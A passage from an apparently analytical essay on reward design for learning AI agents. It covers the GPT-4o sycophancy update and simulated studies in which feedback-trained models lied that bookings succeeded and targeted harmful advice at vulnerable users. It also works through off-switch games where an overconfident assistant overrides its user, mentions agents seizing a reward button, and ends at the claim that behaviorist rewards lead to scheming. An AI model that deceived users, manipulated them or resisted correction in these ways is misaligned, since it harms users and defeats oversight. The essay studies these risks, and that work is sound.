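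Critics of the argument reply that failures will come early and teach developers what to fix. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the risk depends on when patches stop working. If they stop working before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment to make further progress. If they hold until AI is well past that point, AI can do much of the alignment research first. The danger is that they fail in between, when AI can automate capabilities research but not yet alignment research. Another commenter doubted that companies learn from failures at all, since they keep releasing systems that are predictably exploitable.

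The dangerous case seems fairly likely, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure than progress on alignment. A faster program is easy to recognize, while experts have argued for years about whether particular alignment ideas work. Byrnes thinks an AI rewarded for alignment research would learn to produce whatever convinces people, which can include bad arguments.

Another reply is that penalties for cheating tell an agent what people want. Suppose honest work earns 10, undetected cheating earns 15, and detected cheating earns −35. If d is the chance of detection, cheating pays when

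15(1 − d) − 35d > 10

which means when d is below 10 percent. A penalty of −485 lowers the threshold to 1 percent. An agent that can estimate d therefore learns to be honest wherever people are likely to check, and the cheating that remains is the kind they are least likely to find. The agent may instead learn to dislike cheating in general, which would be goal misgeneralization in the designers' favor. But if it goes on learning, any cheating that it stumbles into and gets away with will weaken that dislike.

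Byrnes suggests a way to make feedback much harder to fool. A person holds a reward button and presses it only when sure they won't regret it later, perhaps with an option to undo the training if they do. Someone who asks an AI to earn $1 billion can check the bank account, wait, and investigate before pressing the button. The commenter objected that keeping people involved would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that people would judge only the final result, just as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

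This is the best form of grounded reward, and it would address the problem of research papers that are plausible but wrong and programs that don't run. It requires an agent that can learn from rare rewards, which Byrnes expects to exist before human-level AI does. But he compares the approach to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug, and says that it works only until the AI can seize the button. Keeping the button's controls in a guarded underground bunker would delay that and leave more time to make money.

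Silver and Sutton also count on the slowness of physical experience, which gives people time to react in fields where the agent has to wait for results. But people have to wait for the same results. If a health assistant's advice causes harm after ten years, its users may report being satisfied until then. And an agent doesn't need years to learn how to mislead a supervisor.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes responded with a thread. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AIs that "don't even exist yet" are really threatening, or whether people are projecting their fear of the other onto them. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton's essay is full of reasoning about agents that don't exist yet. According to *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that September that some organizations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit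 from it. Even if some do, their motives don't affect whether a planning agent would evade correction.

### When ChatGPT learned from its users' approval

OpenAI has already tried adding user satisfaction to its rewards, in an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. The updated model, whose release finished on April 25, 2025, turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

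The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This reward and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

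The checks before release didn't stop it. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Silver and Sutton could fairly cite this as a bad reward that people noticed and fixed within days, with user feedback among the signals OpenAI was monitoring.

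The fix was easier for OpenAI than it would be for the agents Silver and Sutton describe, for two reasons. OpenAI could go back to a frozen earlier model, whereas restoring an old copy of an agent that learns all the time would also erase everything useful it had learned since. And approval was only one of several rewards, so the company could judge the model by other standards, whereas in Silver and Sutton's sketch satisfaction is the standard. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Using longer-term feedback would help only with users who come to regret the flattery.

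### Learning whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested the danger in simulation some months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated the conversations as those users would, and they trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

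In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it agreed, so within a few rounds of training the model was encouraging them.

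Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2 percent did. The model had information suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Suppose an answer earns 1 if the user approves of it and 0 otherwise. A model then averages 0.98 if it gives everyone sound advice, 0.02 if it gives everyone harmful encouragement, and 1 if it gives each user the kind of answer they approve of. Telling users apart adds only 0.02 to the average for sound advice, but the model learned to do it. It gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

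This is a serious problem for correction by feedback, because the people being harmed give approval and the other 98 percent have nothing to report. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between the targeting model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried fixes that a developer might use. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it accounted for up to three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy,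 and it required no foresight from the model.

The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers concede that one setting, in which users who took harmful advice went on to enjoy the results, was unrealistic. The harmful behavior also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But when the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps of conversation, the training was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about agents that pursue satisfaction over months.

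Later work found that the result depends on the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. It measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more in the settings where a general chatbot gave advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72).

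The therapy chatbot had a description of each user's character, whereas the general chatbot had to infer vulnerability from how a message was written, which may favor more capable models. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model could earn high approval safely, for instance by improving its tone. Their training method compared five answers to the same message, so it mostly strengthened what the model already tended to say. Williams and colleagues had selected the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful answer more influence. Safety training seems to offer some protection when a model explores little, but Silver and Sutton want agents that explore a lot.

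The models in both experiments had clues about which users to exploit. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when a model can't see what its users want. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to give emotional support to simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The reward was the user's emotional reaction. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In half of the posts, the forum had judged the writer to be at fault.

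The original model told 34 percent of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without any validation-seekers left this figure about the same, but it rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population. The model could still distinguish people at fault from the rest as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with anyone. Asking for honesty hardly helped, since across the runs with validation-seekers, the figure rose 11 points for people who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for people who didn't.

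When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it began tailoring its endorsements to that goal. It endorsed at least 96 percent of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on most others. A personal agent that follows one user for years would presumably learn what that user likes to hear, so it would be closer to a model that can see the user's goal. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model on each user's feedback would make the problem worse, yet Javed hopes to let every user teach their own copy.

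### Agents that are unsure of the goal

In all of these experiments, the model treated approval as the thing to maximize. It could instead treat approval, or even the reward function itself, as evidence of what people want. Inverse reward design applies this idea to the code that a designer writes. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward, R̃, because it would lead to good behavior in the situations the designer had in mind. It then estimates the probability of each possible true reward, R*:

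P(R* | R̃) ∝ P(R̃ | R*) · P(R*)

Suppose the designer of the fitness assistant rewarded recorded steps and never thought of paint shakers. In the situations they imagined, recorded steps and real steps were the same, so they would have written the same reward whichever of the two they cared about. The code therefore gives the assistant no reason to prefer one interpretation of the reward over the other. When the assistant comes across a shaker, it should notice that the two interpretations conflict.

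The agent's next choice depends on how it handles uncertainty. If it averages over the interpretations, as Dewey's agent does, it will choose the shaker even when it is 90 percent sure that real steps matter. If it judges each plan by its worst plausible score, as Cohen's pessimistic agent does, it will coach honestly, because that plan's worst score is 17 and the shaker's is 13.

The agent could also ask its designer about the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* describes a system that asks the designer to choose between several reward functions or to set the weights on a few features. In tests with a simulated shopping assistant and a navigation task, this led to better decisions than inference from a single reward function. However, the system can ask only about distinctions it can represent, so if it doesn't distinguish recorded steps from real ones, it won't ask which of them should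 count.

Assistance games extend the idea to everything a person does. The person and the agent both aim to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. The agent has to learn it from what the person says and does, including any attempt to switch the agent off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can go ahead with an action, which may include disabling its off switch, switch itself off, or let a human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty as a probability distribution over U, the action's utility to the human, with switching off worth 0.

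If the human always chooses correctly, the action happens only when U is positive. Letting the human decide is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as high as the value of either alternative. The robot therefore has its own reason to leave the switch alone.

Suppose the fitness assistant has designed a tough new program that will be worth +10 to its user if it suits them and −20 if it injures them. If p is the probability that it suits them, going ahead is worth 10p − 20(1 − p). If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting them decide is worth

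10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

The table compares the options.

| Assistant's confidence (p) | Go ahead | Let the user decide, if never wrong | Let the user decide, if wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

If the user is never wrong, the assistant always gains by deferring, but the gain shrinks from 10 points to 0.2 as the assistant becomes more confident. Even a small loss from asking would then outweigh the gain. If the user is wrong 10 percent of the time, the assistant stops deferring once it is about 95 percent confident.

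This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, since a fallible user will sometimes reject a program that would have helped. The danger is that the assistant may be confident because it misunderstands people. Suppose it starts out 50 percent sure that a type of program is good, and believes that users click thumbs-up for 90 percent of good programs and 30 percent of bad ones. Each thumbs-up then triples the odds that the type is good. After three, the odds are 27 to 1, or about 96 percent, and the assistant stops asking. But if users click thumbs-up just as often for bad programs that flatter them, those three clicks gave no information about whether the programs were good or merely flattering.

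An assistant can also misjudge how often its user is wrong. If it is 80 percent confident, it should defer to a user who errs 10 percent of the time. But if it believes the user errs 40 percent of the time, it values deferring at 3.2 and going ahead at 4, so it overrides the user. Pressing the off switch may not change its decision, because it attributes the press to user error.

Deference of this kind therefore lasts only while the agent is unsure, and Silver and Sutton's agents would be gathering evidence all the time. Designers could keep the agent unsure for longer by having it consider many ways feedback might mislead it. But they would still have to specify how people's behavior relates to their interests, which is at least as hard as writing a reward function. The off-switch game also defines its robot to pursue what the human wants, whereas an agent trained on thumbs-ups may pursue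 the thumbs-ups themselves and can be quite certain about how to get them.

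## What the human brain shows about reward functions

The human brain seems to learn from reward, and most people come to care about at least some other people for their own sake. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that some reward function can make an agent care about others. If he is right, premise 3, that designers can find the right reward function, is at least not hopeless, even though many of the rewards programmers have tried went wrong once an agent pursued them hard.

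The argument holds only if the brain learns by RL in a sense that matters here and its reward function is what makes people care about one another. Programmers must also be able to write a similar reward function, and that function must still work in a mind far more capable than a person's.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Data on how animals learn to make predictions helped inspire temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found something very like its error signal in the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. A monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when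 the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells dropped below their normal rate of firing exactly when the juice should have come.

The temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), behaves the same way. Once the agent in the corridor has learned that room C is worth 1, leaving through the door produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If it leaves and no reward comes, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. If someone puts the agent in room A without warning, the positive error occurs there, at the first sign of a coming reward.

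Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning, which a match between two curves can't prove. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound then added to the light, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that artificially activating a rat's dopamine cells was enough to make it learn about such an extra cue, and that inhibiting the cells had the same effect as a disappointing result.

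Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they list results that don't fit. Only 55 to 80 percent of the original cells behaved as the theory predicts, and dopamine cells that connect to other parts of the brain often behave differently. Researchers have known since 2013 that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the standard theory predicts no error then. A small change to how value grows near the goal would explain the rise, but the debate continues.

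Some researchers want to replace the theory. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives an animal about when a reward will come. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object that models of temporal-difference learning in the brain have assumed a ready-made timer for every stimulus. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* defends the theory, partly because dopamine cells respond when a reward comes earlier or later than predicted.

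Most of this dispute is about the exact learning rule, so it need not undermine the existence proof. The proof requires only an innate signal for good and bad, and learned values that follow that signal and guide people's choices. In a reply under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that whether the brain does RL is "definitely controversial", and that much of the controversy is about definitions. The brain does RL if the term covers anything that makes actions more common when they lead to good results, but not if it covers only the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under that name.

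According to *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, dopamine is also critical for learning about events that carry no reward. If people learn a lot this way, their reward function explains less of their character. Sutskever told Patel that people are only "semi-RL agents", because their emotions make them tire of one reward and move on to another. If a designer copied the brain's social drives but left out this tiring, human behavior would not be evidence of how the resulting agent would behave.

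### The rewards that evolution wrote

In the model that Schultz and colleagues describe, dopamine cells receive information about reward from elsewhere in the brain. The model explains how a monkey learns that a light predicts juice, but it assumes that juice is good.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem to explain where such judgments come from. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and a few other areas, which start with more or less random connections and learn during life. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain circuits that the genome specifies in detail. These circuits supply the brain's reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

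Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, thinks the reward function may be the most important part of how the brain learns. He told Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers like mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution produced many complicated objectives for different brain areas and stages of development, and that these help people learn so much from so little data.

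Marblestone and Patel discussed two pieces of evidence. The first is that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only a small part concerns the brain. That is far too little to store what an adult knows, but a reward can be as short as a line of code, so the genome has room for a thousand of them. The second comes from surveys of cell types, especially in mice, which found far more kinds of cell in the steering subsystem than in the cortex. Marblestone argues that a circuit needs distinctive cells to wire itself correctly without learning, whereas a learning system can repeat the same few kinds.

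The surveys fit Marblestone's view but don't establish it. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, and would presumably need specialized cells for those jobs anyway. Marblestone acknowledges that nobody knows what most of the circuits do. His cost functions also include signals that train the brain to make predictions, so his claim covers more than reward. Language models with much simpler objectives have since produced major mathematical proofs, so great ability probably doesn't require an elaborate reward function. But those models trained on vastly more data than any person sees, and Marblestone wants to explain how people manage with less.

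If evolution wrote these rewards, one might expect them to pay for having descendants. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto explained in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) why they generally would not. They distinguish the reward an agent learns from, r, from a fitness score, F, that measures how well its whole life went. The best reward to build in is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average, across the environments the agent might be born into:

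r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r)

In one simulation, fitness depended only on the agent not being hungry, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best reward function depended on thirst as well as hunger.

The best reward also depends on the limits of the learner. Suppose a designer wants an animal to get as many meals as possible, and gives it a reward of 1 per meal. The animal can eat a seed now, for one meal, or plant it and have ten meals fifty steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, those ten later meals are worth about 0.05, so the animal eats the seed. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for planting, planting is worth about 1.05, so the animal plants the seed and gets more meals.

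This is encouraging for designers, who may be able to get the behavior they want without writing down everything they value. But a reward that suits one learner may not suit a cleverer one. An animal that learns to dig up the seed and replant it will collect another reward of 1 each time and never grow anything. Evolution arrived at rewards that suit human learners through trial and error over an enormous number of lives, most of which ended badly, and the designers of a powerful agent can't test its reward function that way.

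### A desire with no sensor

It is easy to imagine how a genome could encode some drives. Sutskever gave Patel the example of food that smells good. Smell depends on chemicals, so a genome could specify a connection from the cells that detect them to the dopamine cells. But people also care about what others think of them, and no sensory cell detects social standing. The brain has to infer it from a lot of information. Sutskever doesn't know how evolution built in this concern, but he thinks it did so quite recently, and reliably enough that even people with serious mental conditions tend to care.

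Sutskever guessed that the genome might specify a location in the cortex and make activity there rewarding, since cortical regions are in roughly the same place in everyone. Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual area. Sutskever then rejected his own guess for an even stronger reason. Some children have half their brain removed, and all the usual regions then develop in the remaining half, so the regions' locations can't be fixed.

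The same problem arose for LeCun's robot, which was supposed to find human pain unpleasant. Byrnes had worked on the human version since 2019 and in 2024 set out an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

The brainstem has its own crude senses. One part of it processes vision separately from the cortex and reacts to simple patterns, such as something small that skitters. Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk all trigger the same signal in the steering subsystem. He calls it the "thinking of a conspecific" signal, where a conspecific is a member of one's own species.

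At first, the signal comes on only when another person is present. To explain how a thought can have the same effect, Byrnes adds a predictor, a small learning circuit in or near the amygdala that receives input from the cortex and learns to predict an innate reaction. When the brainstem detects a spider, for example, the predictor strengthens its connections from whichever cortical cells are active, including those that represent the idea of a spider. If somebody later says there is a spider on your back, the same cells activate the predictor, and you flinch without having seen anything. In the same way, cells that represent people come to switch on the conspecific signal when you only think about someone. The predictor selects these cells by what they predict, so it doesn't matter where in the cortex they are. That would explain why social desires survive the loss of half the brain.

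The predictor has to learn from the right thoughts. In Byrnes's example, a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, and the person should not become afraid of Taylor Swift as a result. He suggests that the brainstem first draws the person's attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only from what they think about after that.

The next step is to detect what another person feels. Another predictor learns which patterns in your cortex go with your own pleasure, pain or stress. When the conspecific signal comes on, Byrnes thinks, the brainstem briefly turns your attention away from your own body. If you are looking at your boss, Zoe, and a pattern for stress is active, it comes from your idea of Zoe and not from how you feel. The steering subsystem therefore receives two signals it can use, one for "person" and one for "stress". The predictor doesn't learn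 during such moments, so your own calm doesn't train it to ignore Zoe's stress.

The steering subsystem then turns the other person's apparent feeling into reward. Its size depends on how important the encounter feels, and its sign depends on whether the person counts as a friend or an enemy. As a simplified formula,

reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

where friendship is negative for an enemy and pleasure is negative for someone who is suffering. Some made-up numbers show how this would work:

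| Person you are thinking of | Importance | Friendship | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor you like, pleased | 0.2 | +1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| A boss you like, pleased | 0.8 | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| A boss you like, upset | 0.8 | +1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| An enemy, in pain | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |

So far, this explains why you want your friends to be happy, but not why you want them to think well of you. Byrnes's answer is that the circuit responds most strongly when Zoe turns toward you, meets your eye or says hello, and at those moments she is nearly always thinking about you. If she looks pleased, she is probably pleased with you. After thousands of such moments, you have learned to want people to be pleased with you. This is close to the desire that puzzled Sutskever, and you can learn it without the genome encoding a concept of reputation.

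### How good the answer is

Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes essentially has an answer to Sutskever's question, but also called the work "very speculative". Byrnes, a former physicist, is very confident that the steering subsystem contains detectors for people and that predictors learn from them. He is less sure how the brain reads other people's feelings, and he describes the circuits for particular drives as new, speculative and "oversimplified at best". He still called the theory a sketch in the third version of his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, posted in May 2026.

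The main strength of Byrnes's proposal is that it shows how the problem could be solved at all, using parts that brains are known to have or could plausibly have. There is little direct evidence for it. Byrnes doesn't know where the conspecific signal is, but he suggests looking for it by finding the brainstem's face detector and testing each group of cells it connects to. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly toward. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

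The theory is also flexible enough to explain rather different observations after the fact. Byrnes argues that one circuit can produce compassion and the wish for admiration in different proportions, depending on when it fires. He imagines a woman named Phoebe who hardly reacts to a glimpse of someone or a distant voice, but does react to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so her wish for admiration grows stronger than her compassion. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they react strongly to distant signs of people and find eye contact overwhelming. The theory also makes a testable prediction, which he hasn't checked, that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion.

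### Whether empathy comes free

If Byrnes is right, designers would have to build complicated machinery into an agent to make it care about people. Sutskever hopes for something easier. He told Patel that human empathy, including empathy for animals, probably emerges because we model others with the same circuits we use to model ourselves, since that is most efficient. A sentient AI might then come to care about other sentient beings without anyone specifying the details.

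The researcher Beren Millidge made a more detailed argument in 2023, which Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*. A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to generalize from the situations it has experienced. Its representation of somebody else getting a hug probably overlaps a good deal with its representation of getting a hug itself, so the value it has learned for its own hugs will spread to other people's.

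Byrnes agrees that this happens, but thinks it quickly disappears. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but only until the first bite. Likewise, if getting a hug feels good and you feel nothing when your friend Ahmed gets one, your brain should soon learn the difference.

A small calculation shows why both are partly right. Suppose a brain estimates the value of a hug by adding two weights, one for "hug" and one for who is getting it. All the weights start at 0, and each error changes the two weights used in the estimate by the same amount.

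| Experience | Value of own hug | Value of Ahmed's hug |
|---|---|---|
| Many hugs of its own, each with a reward of 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, then many of both kinds, with a reward of 0 for Ahmed's | 1 | 0 |

After the first stage, the weights for "hug" and "me" are 0.5 each, so Ahmed's hug is worth 0.5 even though it has never brought any reward. In Millidge's account, this value is empathy. In the second stage, the brain learns a negative weight for "Ahmed" and the empathy disappears. The empathy lasts only if something prevents this correction. In Byrnes's theory, the predictor of feelings doesn't learn while you are thinking about someone else, and Ahmed's happiness produces a real reward that keeps its value up.

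One commenter on Byrnes's post defended free empathy differently, arguing that the most efficient way to predict people is to simulate them with your own brain, and that simulating a feeling partly produces it. But another described winning a strategy game at the last minute and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay, knowing very well how the opponent felt. Byrnes accepts that people simulate one another by default, but denies that this makes them kind.

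Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, takes a third position. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, she argues that people learn to catch one another's feelings by association. When a happy baby smiles and its mother smiles back, the baby learns to associate the sight of a smile with feeling happy. In one study she cites, parents and infants matched each other's behavior about once a minute when face to face, and in 79 percent of cases the parent was copying the infant. Rats freeze at the sight of another rat getting an electric shock only if they have felt a shock themselves. A careful study of more than a hundred newborns found no sign that they imitate gestures.

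This evidence counts against an innate mechanism for matching feelings, but it doesn't show that kindness needs no innate basis. Heyes distinguishes catching another person's feeling from acting on it, which may mean comforting or hurting them. She also accepts that genes influence how empathetic people are, perhaps through their social motivation. Byrnes could accept much of her account, since the predictors in his theory learn to recognize feelings from experience. The innate parts of his theory are mainly the signal that a person is present and the reward that follows.

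If Heyes is right, an AI's empathy would depend heavily on its upbringing. A baby and its mother have similar faces and bodies, and often have the same feelings at the same time because the same things happen to them. A program running in a data center has little of this in common with people. Sutskever's proposal has the same weakness, because the circuits an AI uses to model itself would fit other AIs better than they fit us. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about all of them equally might give humans little weight.

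### Most people, some of the time

In Byrnes's theory, the circuit that makes you glad when a friend is happy also makes you glad when an enemy suffers. He doesn't treat this as a malfunction, and he proposes a similar circuit that makes people enjoy being feared. Even if the theory is wrong, people feel spite as well as compassion. Byrnes claims only that the human reward function leads to compassion "at least, sometimes". A designer who copied that function faithfully would copy the spite too. Leaving out the spite would mean using a modified function that isn't known to work.

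Reward may also make people kind in a much simpler way. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argued that children depend on others, that being nice is useful almost everywhere, and that people can learn it from quite selfish rewards. Byrnes answered that we drop habits once our situation changes. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't keep thinking driving was wrong once he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for not caring how their parents feel, even though they still depend on them.

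Byrnes's answer works for habits that stop being useful, but being nice mostly remains useful throughout adult life. To decide between the two views, we would have to look at kindness that can't benefit the giver, such as an anonymous gift to a stranger abroad. People do make such gifts, which favors Byrnes's view, although a habit might carry over to cases where it brings no benefit. The question matters for AI because if people are kind because they need one another, a powerful agent that needs nobody would have no such reason to be kind.

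Psychopathy is the hardest case for the existence proof. People with psychopathy, some of them highly intelligent, usually understand what others feel but are little moved by it. This is evidence against the idea that caring comes with a good model of other minds, and it supports Byrnes's view that caring takes special machinery. But psychopathy also suggests that the machinery is easy to disrupt. A psychopath has a human brain, nearly the same genes as anyone else, and often an ordinary family. A programmer's imitation of the brain would differ from a typical brain far more than a psychopath's does.

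The causes of psychopathy are disputed. The same commenter claimed that many psychopaths learned antisocial behavior from childhood abuse, when being nice brought them no benefit, and that many behave well in stable surroundings. If so, a suitable reward function also needs a suitable environment, which is another reason to doubt premise 5. Byrnes's example of Phoebe suggests a different cause, in which the circuit is intact but fires at the wrong moments. Phoebe isn't a psychopath, but a more extreme version of her might be close to one.

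### What evolution failed to get

The designer of a learning agent wants one outcome but has to build in rewards for other things, as evolution did. By the standard of reproductive fitness, evolution's success has been mixed. People have sex with contraception, and they eat ice cream until it damages their health. In both cases they get what their innate drives reward, but satisfying those drives no longer leads to more descendants. The faults are in the reward, and cleverer people with more technology can exploit them further.

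Patel suggested a more hopeful view. The brainstem doesn't encode what counts as success in a modern city, but the cortex learns it, and ancient drives still make people pursue it eagerly. He wondered whether this was successful alignment, and it is in the sense that old drives still control a much newer kind of mind. An AI designer might be content with that, since a drive to care about people would be valuable in itself, not just as a means to having descendants.

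But people also satisfy their social drives in ways that help nobody. They grow fond of dolls and fictional characters, and they avoid thinking about suffering that would upset them. Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that people can ignore the feelings of someone who has no power over them without facing any consequences. In Byrnes's theory, the crude detectors that start the process respond to anything enough like a face or a voice. An agent with a similar reward and much greater abilities could surround itself with artificial faces that always look delighted. It might also learn to avoid thinking about real people.

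How people treat other animals is the closest thing we have to a test of whether a more capable mind will care about less capable ones. Sutskever counts our empathy for animals as a hopeful sign, though he grants that one might argue there isn't enough of it. The same reward function leads many people to grieve for a dog and eat factory-farmed chicken. Humans have done some animals a great deal of good, but few of us would want a more capable species to treat us as we treat most of them. The existence proof is therefore weakest at its last step. It shows that beings of roughly equal strength who need one another can care about each other, but it is little evidence of how a mind that has outgrown that need would behave.

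### Whether programmers could copy it

Whatever makes people care about one another has to fit in a small part of the genome, which offers some hope of working out what it is. Marblestone pointed out that only a tiny number of genes separate us from chimpanzees, and those genes have to account for differences in the cortex as well as in social instincts. But even a short program can be very hard to guess, and the genome's instructions work only together with a human body, a long childhood and a cortex that learns in a particular way.

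In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes reverse-engineering these instincts as a path to safer AI. He and Marblestone both want to start by mapping how brain cells connect. Marblestone said that a report from a year or two earlier had estimated that mapping the first whole mouse brain would cost several billion dollars, and that a group his organization supports hopes to reduce this to a few tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Marblestone thinks researchers may need to map only its steering subsystem, plus the whole brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He estimated that a concerted effort to do this would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

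He admitted that the work would make little difference if transformative AI arrived within a few years, though in December 2025 he guessed it was closer to ten years away. A map can also show only that one group of cells connects to another, so researchers would still have to work out that the first group means "person" and the second means "friend". Comparing species could help, because a circuit found in sociable animals but not in solitary ones is a good candidate for a social drive.

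### An agent with a brain's way of learning

Byrnes expects the most capable AI to be brain-like, meaning it would use methods similar to the brain's to invent technologies and carry out complex projects. He thinks it would be an actor-critic agent with a model of the world, of a kind nobody has built yet. The human example seems most relevant to such agents, but they would also make reward design harder in several ways.

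A brain-like agent would lack the habits that a language model learns from human text. Byrnes thinks children imitate the people around them largely because they care about those people's approval. Caring about approval depends on social drives, which the agent would lack unless someone built them in.

The agent would also keep learning after its designers had checked its values, so those values could drift. It would invent new plans and choose among them using values learned in more ordinary situations. People do this too, but when one person has an odd plan, others of similar ability usually resist it.

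Finally, programmers would have to write the reward function before the agent had any concepts. A developer can tell a language model in plain English to avoid causing pain because the model already has some concept of pain. A new brain-like agent has none, so its reward function can refer only to what its sensors detect and to signals its designers have built in. Evolution worked under the same restriction. If Byrnes is right, it produced crude detectors that train predictors, and these predictors come to respond to the right concepts once the brain has learned them.

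Byrnes complains that innate drives are neglected, so engineers may well learn to build such a mind before they know how to give it a good reward function. A company could copy the brain's learning methods, reward the agent for making a profit, and have a very capable agent to sell. The agent would lack the social drives, and its performance at work might not reveal this.

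## Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Rewards for making a profit, winning at Othello, lowering a patient's heart rate or pleasing a user depend only on what happens in the world. Byrnes calls these behaviorist rewards, after a school of psychology that studied outward behavior and refused to discuss thoughts. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that any such reward would eventually lead a capable agent to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. If he is right, premise 3 fails for nearly every reward function that RL researchers have tried, and designers have to look for a different kind.

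### How a penalty for lying can teach concealment

The argument has four steps:

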